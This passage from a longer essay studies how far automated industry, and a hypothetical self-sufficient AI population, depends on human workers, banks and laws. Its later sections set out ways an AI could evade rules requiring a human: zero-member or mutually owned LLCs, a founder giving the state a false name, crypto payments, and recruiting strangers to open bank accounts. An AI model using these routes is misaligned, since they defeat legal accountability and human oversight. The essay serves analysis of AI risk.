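When Markoff (2012) visited the Philips shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, for his *New York Times* article *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, its 128 robot arms ran three shifts a day all year. According to a longer version of the article, copied on the blog intuitivefred888 (2013), the plant had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as its sister plant in China. Tilley reports only nine production workers at a Philips razor plant in the Netherlands, outnumbered by robots more than 14 to 1, a ratio that fits the 128 arms. The most likely reason for the difference is that Tilley left out everyone who did not work directly on the product.

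Claims about automation at Xiaomi's phone plant near Beijing have grown as they spread. The company's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video reported by New Atlas that machines do all of the "key processes". Xiaomi puts automation across the whole production line at 81%, and people still supervise and maintain the machines, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* nevertheless reported that the plant has no workers on site. The speed in that headline is also doubtful. The plant's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year comes to about one every three seconds around the clock, and *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) gives half that speed.

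Siemens' industrial controller plant in Amberg, Germany, is an example of automated production with a wide variety of products. Siemens' *Digital transformation* lists 17 million components a year, about 1,200 products and 350 production changeovers a day, or one every four minutes. The plant is highly automated but still has many workers. Siemens' two Amberg plants employ around 4,500 people, according to Industrial Production's *Siemens builds future factory in Amberg*, though that figure includes development staff and a second product range. The company plans another plant there by 2030, with driverless transport and humanoid robots, according to Singsit (2026).

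### One night at Samsung's chip plants

In a modern chip plant, carriers on overhead rails move wafers between machines, so few people need to touch them. A labor dispute at Samsung Electronics in South Korea in April 2026 gave a rough idea of how much output such a plant loses when people stay away. Many workers went to a protest over pay and then skipped the night shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to the union, output of memory chips fell by 18%, and output in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, fell by 58% (Jin 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). Samsung declined to discuss the figures.

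Individual lines varied much more. The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* put the smallest drop in output at 3.2%, on a memory line, and the largest at 74.3%, on a foundry line. It explained that memory lines make a few standard products in huge numbers and need little attention once they are stable, while a foundry makes dozens or hundreds of designs at once and needs skilled people at many steps.

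The 18% figure does not show that a memory plant without people would keep 82% of its output. Nobody has published how many workers stayed, and eight hours is a short time. The figures also measure how many wafers moved through the lines, according to TrendForce, rather than how many good chips came out.

The union planned a longer strike, lasting 18 days from May 21, and Samsung believed it could cause a full shutdown, Fortune (2026) reported. Samsung asked a court to keep essential staff at work, and the court largely agreed. *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* (송, 2026) lists loading new wafers and managing their flow between machines among the jobs that had to continue at normal levels. Fire protection, ventilation and drainage also had to keep their staff, according to Financial News (2026). Wafers that wait too long between steps can be ruined, and the court noted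 that damaged equipment is slow and expensive to restore.

Samsung said this protective work needed about 7,000 people, or 8.9% of its chip division, while the union thought weekend staffing would be enough, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Samsung had a reason to give a high number, since anyone it kept on duty could not strike. But even the union's proposal kept some workers on duty. A wage deal averted the strike, so neither estimate was tested.

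### The work that remains

The remaining jobs in these plants fall into seven kinds.

| Work | How often | Where the people are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and product changes | Daily with many products, rare with one | Mostly in the plant | Amberg's 350 changeovers a day |
| Repair and cleaning | Small jobs daily, large ones rarely | Plant crew, then the equipment maker | Maintenance staff at Xiaomi |
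| Quality judgment | Daily | In the plant | Checking parts by eye at Tsukuba |
| Handling exceptions | Daily | In the plant or on call | Samsung's foundry lines |
| Loading and shipping | From daily to monthly | In the plant, and truck drivers | Loading wafers at Samsung |
| Programming | When the product or process changes | Plant engineers and robot suppliers | Teaching robots new shaver parts |
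| Building the plant | Once, and at each rebuild | Outside contractors | The Drachten assembly line |

Machines are taking over parts of several of these jobs. At FANUC's motor-parts plant, they now change the jaws that grip a workpiece and top up the cutting fluid, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. In its sheet-metal plant, they clean the dies that shape the metal, according to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*. FANUC says that checking parts by eye and checking screws are still difficult to automate at Tsukuba.

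Production depends on rare jobs as well as the daily ones a visitor would see. Assembly Magazine reports that an outside German firm designed and built the Drachten shaver line. The robots' supplier told the magazine that switching to a new product takes a few minutes of teaching and no new hardware. Somebody still has to do that teaching, and the claim covers only products that the line's builders allowed for. More generally, Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes one by one.

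Jobs done only rarely have a long time until failure, in the last section's terms. A factory missing only the people who build plants might run normally for years, but one with nobody to handle exceptions might have trouble by the first morning.

### What ends a thirty-day run

Suppose a plant like Tsukuba tries to run alone for thirty days. Tsukuba has 13 groups of four to six machine tools, so assume 65 machines, each finishing a part every half hour. Over 720 hours they need 93,600 rough parts. Someone has to stock the warehouse with these beforehand, and there must be space for the same number of finished parts. If nothing breaks, the run ends when the rough parts run out, so loading limits how long the plant can run alone. This fits Kusuda's complaint that reports on FANUC's unattended system covered only its robots and left out the material handling that made it possible.

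Many runs would not get that far. A dropped part or a blocked sensor can stop a machine until a person clears the fault. The table, also an illustration, shows how many machines would still be running if such stoppages happened at random and nobody cleared them.

| Average time between stoppages | After one night (8 hours) | After 3 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 92% | 49% | under 0.1% |
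| 1,000 hours | 99% | 93% | 49% |
| 7,000 hours | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A machine that needs help every 100 hours can run alone through a night shift but not for a month. For nine in ten machines to still be running after thirty days, each would have to run for more than nine months, on average, without help. This is presumably why factories often run unattended overnight but rarely for a month. Seisanzai Japan (2019) visited a Japanese machine-tool plant that can run unattended for up to 72 hours, with operators making the small batches by day. At Tsukuba, FANUC reduces stoppages by having the system retry whenever a camera fails to find a part.

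Larger shelves would allow a longer run, until tool wear and repairs became the limit. Stopping does little harm in a machining plant, because steel parts can sit on a shelf for weeks and the machines can start again when the crew returns. It does more harm in a chip plant, where the wafers spoil and the equipment can be damaged. After an 18-day strike, production at Samsung might have needed another two to three weeks to return to normal, according to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*.

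### Carmakers that went too far

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on robots and new plants in the 1980s. Press reports from its Detroit-Hamtramck plant described robots painting each other instead of the cars, and GM sent some cars to an older plant for repainting. Meanwhile, its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, did much better with ordinary equipment and many workers from a plant GM had closed.

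Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and in 2018 tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 car there. Production fell far behind schedule. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told CBS that April that the company had used too many robots and had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts. He also wrote that the excessive automation was his mistake. Tesla then set up another assembly line in a tent outside, where people did more of the work. One of the abandoned robots was supposed to lay fiberglass mats on battery packs but struggled to pick them up, and Tesla eventually found that the cars did not need the mats.

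Both companies put people back on tasks where parts vary or bend easily and where one stoppage holds up everything behind it. Freitas and Merkle listed similar assembly work that was still largely manual, including routing bundles of wire. According to a source they cited, the barriers to faster lines were the points where a line must slow down or stop when something goes wrong.

These reversals show only that the machines were worse than people at the price, not that they could do nothing. A robot that paints badly has a low fallback quality, while a conveyor system that never works has none. As in Germany after it lost its Russian gas, recovery also depended on people, here engineers who could find the fault and workers who could take over.

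### Plans for empty chip plants

Samsung wants fully unmanned chip plants by 2030. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), citing Korean press, reports that SK hynix, TSMC and Intel have set similar goals for that year. Samsung says that on the packaging lines it has already converted, production staff fell by about 85% and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90%. Those lines are only a fraction of its packaging, the stage that encloses finished chips. Samsung has not published comparable results for the plants that print the circuits.

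SK hynix wants to automate the work of engineers as well as operators. According to 김 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "엔비디아와 자율형 팹 구축"*, one of its vice presidents said that its AI had halved the time needed for tasks such as maintenance and defect analysis, and that the company wants to automate engineers' judgment too. Some of the groundwork is much more basic. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reported in November that the three competitors were working on common charging standards for the mobile robots in their plants.

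Part of Samsung's progress comes from moving work out of the building. When a machine failed, a technician from its maker used to come to the plant, because Samsung kept the data inside for security. Samsung now shares the data with more than 60 equipment suppliers, who can diagnose faults from their own offices. This saves time and travel, but people at the suppliers may still be doing the diagnosis, and somebody or something on site has to replace broken parts.

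Suppose, with invented numbers, that a packaging line needed 100 workers and now needs 15, while its suppliers assign 20 engineers to monitor it remotely. The plant's headcount has fallen by 85%, but the number of people the line depends on has fallen by only 65%. If the 20 engineers left, the line might run for weeks before a fault occurred that only they could trace.

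## How long the last human jobs lasted in industries that were automated

Nobody has yet run a chip plant without people, but some older industries have eliminated a human job that once seemed indispensable. The time between the first machine that did the work and the last person who did it was usually several decades.

The reason the person stayed affects what we can infer from such a delay about dependence on human labor. Sometimes no machine could do the work. Sometimes a machine could do it but cost more than a person, or was useful only if the firm also replaced a lot of other equipment. In other cases a law or a union required a person, or the public wanted one. In every case but the first, machines could take over if the people vanished, provided something could install them in time.

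The dates in the table are approximate where an industry changed gradually.

| Job | First working machine | Most of the work automated | Last person in the job | What kept people in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone operators, AT&T | 1889 | By 1940 | 1978 | Linked equipment, then cost in small towns |
| Elevator operators, US | 1892 to 1950, depending on the building | New elevators by 1959 | A few remain | Doors and controls, then public unease |
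| Hand-loom weavers, Britain | 1780s | About 1850 | A few remain | Very low pay |
| Factory weavers, US | 1814 | By about 1900 | Still employed | Work the looms could not do |
| Lighthouse keepers, Britain | 1907 | Early 1990s | 1998 | Upkeep and cost |
| Flight engineers | 1965 | New airliners in the 1980s | A few remain on old aircraft | Unions and long-lived aircraft |
| Metro drivers | 1983 | Not yet | Still on most lines | Linked equipment and unions |

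### Ninety years at AT&T

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network for about a century, and at first its operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to work out why machines took so long to replace them. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, when a witness to Congress feared that machines would take over the rest within a few years. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed on June 4, 1978.

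Part of the delay before 1919 was technical. A few independent companies adopted Strowger's switch early, mostly in rural exchanges that were hard to staff day and night. But in AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, the machines were no cheaper or better than operators, and they did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. Small towns therefore had a usable alternative to operators years before big cities did, although AT&T installed automatic switches there last.

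Switching calls was also tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. To do without them, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges, more mechanics and another way to bill calls. Callers had always asked for an exchange by name, so engineers put letters on the dial to let people dial the first letters of the name.

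Feigenbaum and Gross model this with one task, such as switching, that enters every activity of the firm, and costs fall further when that task and the others use the same technology. For example, suppose an activity costs 1 before any savings, automating the switching and automating the activity's own task each save 0.1, and using the same technology for both saves 0.15. Doing everything by hand then costs 0.85. Automating only the switching costs 0.90, because the firm loses the benefit of matching technology. Automating both costs 0.65. An engineer who assessed only the switching would reject automating it, although automating both tasks would cut the cost by almost a quarter, before paying for the machines. Gans and Goldfarb's firms also automate tasks together, but because of how workers divide their time.

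After 1919, market size mattered most for the adoption of dial service. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about two million for 2,000 subscribers and a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder as a city grew, and machines saved much more in large cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 people when its exchange was automated. AT&T's legal monopoly does not seem to explain the delay, since regulators let it raise its rates to pay for new equipment. State-owned telephone services took about as long to automate, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

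When about 350,000 American telephone workers went on strike in April 1947, people with dial telephones could still make local calls because automatic exchanges connected them. Those who needed an operator got little beyond emergency service, even though supervisors worked at some of the switchboards. The strike lasted only weeks, so it did not show how long the exchanges would have run without mechanics.

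### The one occupation machines eliminated

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. Other occupations vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950* counted 32 occupations in the first group and five in the second. Bessen also found that none of 37 occupations that two researchers had judged fully automatable in 2013, including accountants and couriers, had been completely automated three years later.

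This is good evidence that machines rarely eliminate a whole occupation within sixty years. It is weaker evidence that people were still essential, because an occupation counts as surviving while anyone still does it, for whatever reason. The count would also miss the loss of some occupations, such as lighthouse keepers and flight engineers, because the 1950 census list had no separate entries for them.

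Accounts of when elevators stopped needing operators differ by half a century. Fox News dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says Americans took five decades to become comfortable with it. The Health Care Blog quotes an elevator engineer who dates push buttons to 1892, automatic doors to 1948, and the first elevator without an operator, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. Both could be right if early push-button elevators served small buildings, where a passenger could close the door and ride alone. A busy office tower needed doors that closed automatically and controls that coordinated several cars.

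If so, public unease explains less of the delay than people often assume. Automatic elevators replaced operators quickly once the doors worked. According to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*, most new elevators still weren't automatic in 1950, but nearly all were by 1959. These accounts are all secondhand, though the later dates are consistent. Building owners also had reason to hurry, since a strike by New York's elevator operators in September 1945 had left many offices empty for days.

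### Weavers after 98% of the work had gone

Power looms automated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*). Their wages also rose relative to other workers' because the remaining skills, such as running several looms at once, became more valuable.

The number of weavers depended on how much more cloth people bought as it got cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives a price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth of about 2.1 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. If productivity rises by 10% and prices fall to match, the number of jobs rises by 11% at the 1810 elasticity and falls by 9% at the 1995 elasticity. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

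Neither the rise nor the fall in weaving jobs shows that mills could run without people. The automatic looms of the 1890s changed their own bobbins, but when a thread broke they stopped until a weaver tied it. As in the CES example, a mill that had automated 98% of the work would still have stopped if everyone left. The growth in weaving jobs would have hidden how little of the work people still did.

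Hand-loom weavers lasted for different reasons. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many of them as factory workers, according to MIT's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*. Many disliked factory conditions, and the cotton mills did not grow fast enough to hire them. An official report from 1839, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, says power looms could have woven many of the fabrics still made by hand, and that only the weavers' extremely low wages kept the work with them. Some hand-loom weavers remain today because buyers want their cloth and the law protects its name, as with Harris tweed.

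Bank tellers also outlasted machines that could do much of their work. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, but banks opened 43% more urban branches because each was cheaper to run. Those two figures alone imply about 7% fewer urban tellers. Even so, Bessen found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers nationwide grew by 2% a year after 2000, partly because tellers turned to selling services. Their numbers have since dropped as customers moved to online banking.

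### Lighthouses, cockpits and metros

In 1907 the Swedish engineer Gustaf Dalén patented a valve that turned a gas light on at dusk and off at dawn, so a lighthouse could run for months with nobody there. The last keepers in Britain left in 1998. Keepers also maintained engines and fog signals, and at some remote sites a resident keeper was cheaper than new equipment. Technicians still visit the automated lighthouses, but people are needed there less often.

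The Coast Guard automated Boston Light in 1998, but a keeper stayed until the end of 2023 because Congress had required one. Canada still staffs several dozen lighthouses, partly because sailors and pilots objected to losing the keepers' weather reports.

Flight engineers monitored an airliner's engines, fuel and electrical systems from a third seat in the cockpit. Jets designed for two pilots entered service in 1965, but the American pilots' union wanted a third crew member on some of them, so for years United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s with three. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that a crew of two pilots was safe. The Australian airline Ansett still ordered its Boeing 767s with a flight engineer's station after talks with its unions, although Boeing had designed the aircraft to fly without one. Many older jets that could not fly without an engineer stayed in service for decades.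 One of them, a Boeing 727, was still carrying passengers on scheduled flights in Iran in early 2019.

An automatic train began carrying passengers on a short shuttle line in New York in 1962, with a driver on board because the union insisted. Fire destroyed the train two years later. The metro in Lille, France, opened in 1983 without drivers. It was designed that way, whereas converting an older line requires new signals, new trains and usually doors along every platform. Paris converted its Line 1 in 2011 and 2012. Most metro lines in the world still have drivers.

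During the pension strikes of December 2019, Paris's two driverless metro lines ran almost normally while most of the others closed or ran a few trains. The driverless lines still had staff in their control rooms, and repair crews were available.

### What the last operator has to do

The last workers left after automation often have the hardest work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on chemical plants and aircraft to point out that a designer who wants to eliminate unreliable humans still leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. In a control room, this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

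Even a motivated person can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for only about half an hour before missing things. Taking over from the automation requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who is out of practice makes a process swing above and below a new setting, where an experienced one would move it there smoothly. A failing process also tends to need unusual actions, so the operator, already out of practice, needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never learn to do so. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most training for their operators.

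In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

Like the optics chain, a plant that rarely needs its operator can look independent. Suppose it needs a person to take over at random times, on average once every two years. If the operator left, the plant would have a 96% chance of still running after a month but only an 8% chance after five years. Managers who saw a year without a takeover could easily decide that they no longer needed the operator.

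People may also lose the ability to do the last step before any machine can. The plant would then fail in the next emergency even with an operator present. A blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who supervise AI agents. The same loss of skill would matter in the AI production stack if technicians spent years only watching machines repair chip equipment.

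Bainbridge also expected people to stay in some automated systems where a machine might have been able to do their work. Automating some kinds of operation would cost more than the product justified, and the public would not accept certain high-risk systems without a human.

### Sudden in one town, gradual across a country

Most American towns switched to dialing in a single night, after which the local exchange no longer needed operators for local calls. The whole country took almost sixty years to switch because each town had its own date. Paris Métro Line 1 changed more gradually than a single town did, running driverless trains alongside driven ones for about a year.

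Even within a town, automatic switching reduced the number of telephone operators but did not eliminate them. AT&T's engineers had expected it to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%. In the smaller cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the number of operators fell by nearly half. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still required them. Telephone companies also hired more clerks and mechanics at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. National employment figures would therefore have shown little sign that a city's exchange had been automated.

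Most of the final dates in the table were set by a decision to spend money or change a rule, often long after the machine worked. Santa Catalina's 1978 change, for example, used a kind of switch that already existed. The elevator is the closest to a case where a last technical step set the date, since automatic doors arrived two years before the Dallas elevator. But someone still had to decide to replace each old elevator, so some operators stayed for decades.

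The date of the last human job is a poor guide to when machines became able to do the work. For telephone operators, it is about sixty years too late. The date of the first working machine can instead be decades too early if the machine worked only in easy cases, as the push-button elevator seems to have done.

### Whether general-purpose machines would end jobs faster

These delays come from machines that each did one thing. A robot that could do most physical work might not face the same obstacles. It could have worked at AT&T's existing switchboard, taking requests by voice and writing the billing tickets. The company would not have needed to change the telephones, directories or numbers, and a robot already in mass production might have been affordable on an island of 2,000 people. Linked equipment and small markets, which delayed AT&T for most of a century, would have mattered much less.

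Bessen accepts part of this. In 2019 he limited his predictions to the next ten or twenty years, because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. In the nearer term, he thought AI might fully automate the jobs of some drivers and warehouse workers but would mostly take over parts of other jobs. In an interview for Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, he said that people who imagine machines taking over entire jobs underestimate how complex those jobs are. None of the machines in the history he cites were general, so that history can't show whether the same will be true of more general ones.

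A more general machine would not by itself remove the other causes of delay. Unions and passengers kept people on trains and aircraft that could have run with fewer, and better technology would not necessarily change their minds. *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery Continued* gives an older example from Britain, where union objections were one reason cotton mills made limited use of automatic looms. Weavers feared losing their jobs or having to mind more looms without a matching rise in pay. Such objections would slow automation, but they would not make an AI population any less able to survive alone, because they would disappear if humans did.

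Each of these machines also left work for other people. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators but needed mechanics, and automated lighthouses no longer have keepers but still need technicians. A general-purpose robot would leave no such work if it could do both the operator's and the mechanic's jobs and could repair other robots. Otherwise the exchange would still depend on a person, who might be needed only a few days a year.

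## Laws, banks and institutions that require a human

An AI that could run a power station on its own still could not open the bank account usually needed to buy fuel and pay contractors, because banks want to know which human is responsible. Governments, banks and courts set many such requirements. These rules kept people in some jobs long after machines could do the work, as when Congress required a keeper at Boston Light.

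AI can rely on people because a rule requires a human, or because a technician has a skill that no machine has. A rule can change overnight, and it has force only while there are people to apply it.

### Where a rule requires a person

American banks must collect a name, an address, a date of birth and an identification number from anyone who opens an account. A company can open an account, but for most companies the bank must also identify at least one person who controls it. An AI has no date of birth, so it can only use an account that a person or a company opened.

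Only a legal person can own property, make contracts or sue. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is not. American law lets software agree to a contract if the agreement binds a legal person. When an online shop automatically accepts an order, for example, the contract binds the shop's owner. Responsibility for harm also falls on people and companies. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops a developer from defending a lawsuit by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

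Other rules require a person to take part in the work itself. A licensed operator must be at the controls of an American nuclear reactor whenever it is running, and airlines must fly with at least two pilots. The European Union's AI Act will require that high-risk AI systems, including those that keep the electricity supply safe, be overseen by people who can override or stop them.

People required by a law or a bank often do more than satisfy the rule. Automatic systems can shut down a nuclear reactor, but its operators also start it up and trace faults. Since 2020, some light aircraft have carried a system that can land them if the pilot collapses, which is a fallback for one part of the pilot's job. A reactor operator and a bank account's named customer both count as human in a measure of how much work is automated. But the reactor would run worse without its operator, while the account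 would work just as well without a named person if the bank stopped requiring one.

A rule can also keep an alternative to human labor from developing. If no airline may fly passengers without pilots, nobody gains years of experience with pilotless passenger flights, and even after the rule ended, the machines would be worse at flying them than they might have been.

### Companies with no human members

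In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank or an owner. Bayern suggested that such software could also gain legal standing through a limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company governed largely by a private contract called an operating agreement.

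In this method, a founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular program decides, transfers the computers and the rights to the software to the company, and then withdraws as a member. If the method works, the company has no members but can still own property and sign contracts, and the program makes its decisions.

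The lawyer Matt Scherer objected that courts would not let a limited liability company (LLC) continue after its last member had left, partly because some statutes define an LLC as an organization of one or more persons. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) replied that definitions do not override a statute's operative provisions. New York's law contains such a definition but also describes conditions in which an LLC without members continues. That exception covers a temporary gap in membership, though, and Bayern's argument is weakest where it extends from a temporary gap to a permanent one.

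Bayern also offers methods that avoid the question. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Or the company can have 1,000 human members, all scattered strangers, and an agreement that requires 990 of them to consent to any change. Paying 20 of them to vote no on everything would make change impossible. A founder could also give the state a false name, and the state would be unlikely to notice.

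Only one state would have to accept any of these methods, because American states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes the methods depend on. In a shorter post, Bayern (2019) wrote that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent such companies.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees that the method works and extends it to most kinds of company in most countries, but regards this as a serious danger. LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, since courts can't imprison software. Governments also couldn't find these companies, because they don't know who controls the companies they register. In 2021 Congress tried to address a version of this problem by ordering most small companies to report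 their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed the duty from tens of millions of them.

Whoever is right about the statutes, such a company would let an AI hire people, but the AI would be no less dependent on human labor. LoPucki describes online businesses that already hire people for their offline work. Bayern notes that a company run by software would have to be able to hire a lawyer if it were sued, or it would lose by default.

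### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, without changing the legal status of existing companies (*Idaho Legislation*). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, as well as for things such as weather and plants. North Dakota has passed a similar law, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

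These laws probably don't stop Bayern's method, since in each version the legal person is an ordinary company and the AI only makes its decisions. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill's sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." Even under the bill, an AI might control a company formed in another state, or direct a human manager who only signs the papers.

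Most such proposals are still some way from becoming law. The Ohio bill was in a House committee in April 2026, according to Ohio House's *House Bill 469*. A Missouri House committee voted 10 to 0 in February 2026 for a bill that would bar AI from owning property, according to BillTrack50. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill in March, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026), but the bill seems to have gone no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that a law on AI in schools was one of the state's few AI rules, and that the personhood bill's sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas.

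### How AI agents pay for things

Companies have made it easier for software to spend money. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let an AI agent pay with a customer's card. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the customer signs a digital instruction in advance, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for up to $200. The agent shows the signed instruction to the seller when the customer is away. In all these systems, the money comes from someone who has already passed an identity check.

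In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase released x402, a payment system that doesn't require the buyer to have an account with the seller. A program requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, the program pays, and the site sends the data. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a dollar. In early 2026 Coinbase added wallets designed for AI agents, with spending limits that a person sets.

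With a cryptocurrency wallet, an AI can pay for computing time or hire a freelancer without going through a bank. But the companies that issue the major stablecoins back them with bank deposits and government debt, and can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. In either case, the payment works only because the recipient wants the money, so these systems make it easier for an AI to use human labor but don't replace it.

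### One signature or one repeal

Rules that require a person are easy to satisfy when any person will do. If an AI needed a thousand bank accounts, it could recruit a thousand adults from anywhere in the country, and none of them would need to understand what the accounts were for. Criminals already recruit people to move stolen money through their accounts, some of whom believe they have taken an ordinary job. Replacing nuclear plant operators would be much harder, because the United States has only a few thousand licensed ones and training takes a year or more.

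A legislature or an agency can also remove a requirement for every firm at once. Suppose a country has 50 power stations in which machines can do all the work, but a rule requires one licensed person at each. No station can legally operate without that person, so a survey would find that all 50 need a human. The day after a repeal, it might find that none do, although the machines haven't changed. A sudden fall in the number of staffed stations would then indicate only the date of the repeal.

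If everyone died, none of these rules would constrain AIs. They would not need to show a bank a passport, pass a reactor inspection or buy quartz from a mine's owner. But the rules would still have an effect if they had earlier kept firms from installing the robots that the AIs would then need.

### Would rules delay AI companies for more than two years?

Much therefore depends on how long rules and habits delay the use of machines that are already good enough. Cotra calls this an open research problem, but expects a delay of no more than a couple of years within the AI industry. She reasons that the industry sells little directly to consumers in heavily regulated markets, welcomes new technology, and is already automating its own research as fast as it can. If other firms in the AI production stack moved slowly, AI companies could take over their work. And if the last capabilities take several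 more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will by then be in use throughout the stack, so firms can quickly upgrade to the latest ones.

That describes AI labs and chip designers well, but it is less convincing for the power stations and mines they rely on. An AI company that buys a nuclear plant still needs licensed operators in it. Power projects completed in the United States in 2023 had typically waited about five years between asking to connect to the grid and starting up. Unions can also slow automation, and one at Samsung had already shown in a single night how much output could be lost when its members were absent.

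Her claim also depends on the slowest essential step, because the stack cannot run without it. Suppose the stack has ten such steps, and each has an 80% chance of adopting the machines within two years, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is 11%. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a government that wanted automated chip plants would probably also want automated power. This raises the chance, but an argument for her claim still has to cover all ten steps.

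However, self-sufficiency does not require adoption everywhere. One automated mine for each material could be enough for a small AI population, and a company can look for a place that permits it. Firms in a hurry also find ways around rules. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before it had an air permit for them, arguing that temporary equipment did not need one. AT&T took almost sixty years to automate its exchanges, but it had no rival racing to do the same. A couple of years is plausible for AI research and chip design, but it seems optimistic for the whole stack unless governments decide to remove the barriers.

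### When automation can pay for itself

Automation also needs money, and some of that money comes from workers, who put part of their wages into savings that finance new machines. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which automation no longer needs those savings breakaway. Their model has machinery, workers and artificial labor, which means AI that does work as people do but that firms can build and own like machines. The breakaway surplus is

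B = sₖ × Yₖ + sₐ × Yₐ − T

Yₖ is the income that machinery earns, and Yₐ is the income that artificial labor earns. Each s is the share of the corresponding income that its owners save. T is the minimum investment needed to maintain the machines and the AI and keep automation advancing at a required pace. Automation has broken away when B is above zero, because saving from machinery and artificial labor then covers T without drawing on wages.

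Nothing in the condition concerns whether machines can do every task. The table gives two invented economies, each with a total income of 100.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential steps no machine can do | One | None |
| Income from machinery | 35 | 35 |
| Income from artificial labor | 25 | 35 |
| Wages | 40 | 30 |
| Share of non-wage income saved | 40% | 20% |
| Saving without workers | 24 | 14 |
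| Investment needed | 20 | 20 |
| Breakaway surplus | +4 | −6 |

Economy A has broken away, but it would stop if its workers left. In Economy B, machines could do everything, and people keep only the jobs they do more cheaply than machines. The owners of the machines spend most of their income, so automation continues only if workers save at least 6 of the 30 they earn. If the owners raised their saving rate from 20% to 29%, perhaps because of a tax change, Economy B would break away without any new technology.

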